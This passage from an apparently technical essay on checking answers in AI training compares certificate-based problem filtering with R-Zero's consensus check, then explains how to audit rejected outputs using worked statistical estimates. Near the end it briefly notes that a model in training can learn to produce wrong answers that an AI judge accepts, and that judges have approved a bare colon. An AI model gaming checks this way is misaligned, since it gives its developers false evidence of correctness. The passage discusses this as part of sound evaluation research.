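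Over three rounds, valid problems that the solver never got right made up 4.6%, then 7.0%, then 8.7% of all candidates. The R-Zero procedure keeps a problem only if at least one attempt supports the answer key, so it would have lost many of these. After three rounds of training on the certified problems, a solver's score on a set of competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0%, compared with 30.5% for R-Zero. Its pass@8 rose from 57.0% to 71.4%, while R-Zero's fell slightly.

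The problems that the solver never got right probably contributed little to those gains at first, because GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every attempt fails. They become useful once the solver improves or when training a stronger model.

Requiring a certificate can keep problems that the solver can't answer, which a consensus check would lose, but it loses problems for which the writer can't supply a solution. The share of the writer's pairs that were valid rose from 30.6% at the start of training to 75.5% later. A writer that builds integrals by differentiating known functions may also favour particular kinds of problem. Lai and colleagues report that nearly all of 100 sampled general mathematics problems had distinct structures, but they give no comparable count for R-Zero, so this doesn't show that certificates increased variety.

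For general mathematics, where differentiation can't check the answer, a language model judged each problem and its solution. The solver's overall accuracy still rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, but this kind of judge can accept invalid problems that the integral checker would catch. A translator like Kim and Lee's has a similar trade-off, because a more persuasive explanation can also help a wrong answer pass.

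### Auditing the rejects

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know how many valid answers a check rejects, but ordinary records don't show this. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcome is known only for the cases that someone selected. Protein filters have the same problem when researchers test only the accepted designs, as does any system that discards its rejected outputs.

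The developer can get the missing evidence by drawing a random sample of the rejects and having a more reliable marker judge them. Suppose 30 of 300 sampled rejects are valid. The estimated share is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) = 3.4 percentage points.

The true share is therefore probably between 6.6% and 13.4%. Halving the margin would take 1,200 rejects.

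To calculate a false negative rate from this share, the developer also needs the number of valid answers that the check accepted. If 10% of 10,000 rejects are valid, the check has rejected 1,000 valid answers. That is 2.4% of all valid answers if the check accepted another 40,000, but a third if it accepted only 2,000.

A very small audit can give a misleading estimate of how many rejected answers are correct. Zhu and Kang examined 20 answers that an earlier study had labelled incorrect and found that eight were correct. When they checked the whole collection, they judged 16.4% to be correct and removed them. If that were the true share, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about once in 100 tries, so either the first sample was unrepresentative or the full check missed some correct answers.

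Even a low false-positive rate in the marker can inflate the estimate substantially, because most rejects are usually invalid. If the marker in the example above wrongly approves 5% of the 270 invalid answers, it adds about 13 to the count and raises the estimate from 10% to more than 14%, above the top of the margin of error. Human experts can reduce this problem, but at the pace of the annotators in the study by Pandit and colleagues, they would need about 750 hours to mark 300 long proofs.

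The share of rejected answers that are valid can show whether sending them to a second checker is worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of valid ones on a mathematics test. If a developer sent it 1,000 rejected answers, of which 100 were valid, and its error rates stayed the same, it would restore about 84 valid answers and 302 wrong ones. If 385 were valid, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues, it would restore about 323 valid answers and 207 wrong ones. Training could make this worse, because a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the second checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi also cite AI judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon.

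To find out whether a check is reducing variety, the auditor must also sort the valid rejects by format, method or subject. A simple random sample may include too few of the rarer kinds for this. If one reject in 20 uses an unusual method, a sample of 300 contains only about 15 of them. If five of those are valid, the estimated share of valid answers is 33%, with a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The auditor can instead sample each kind separately. Some of these samples should come from outputs saved before training began, since a kind of answer that the model has stopped writing won't appear among the latest rejects.
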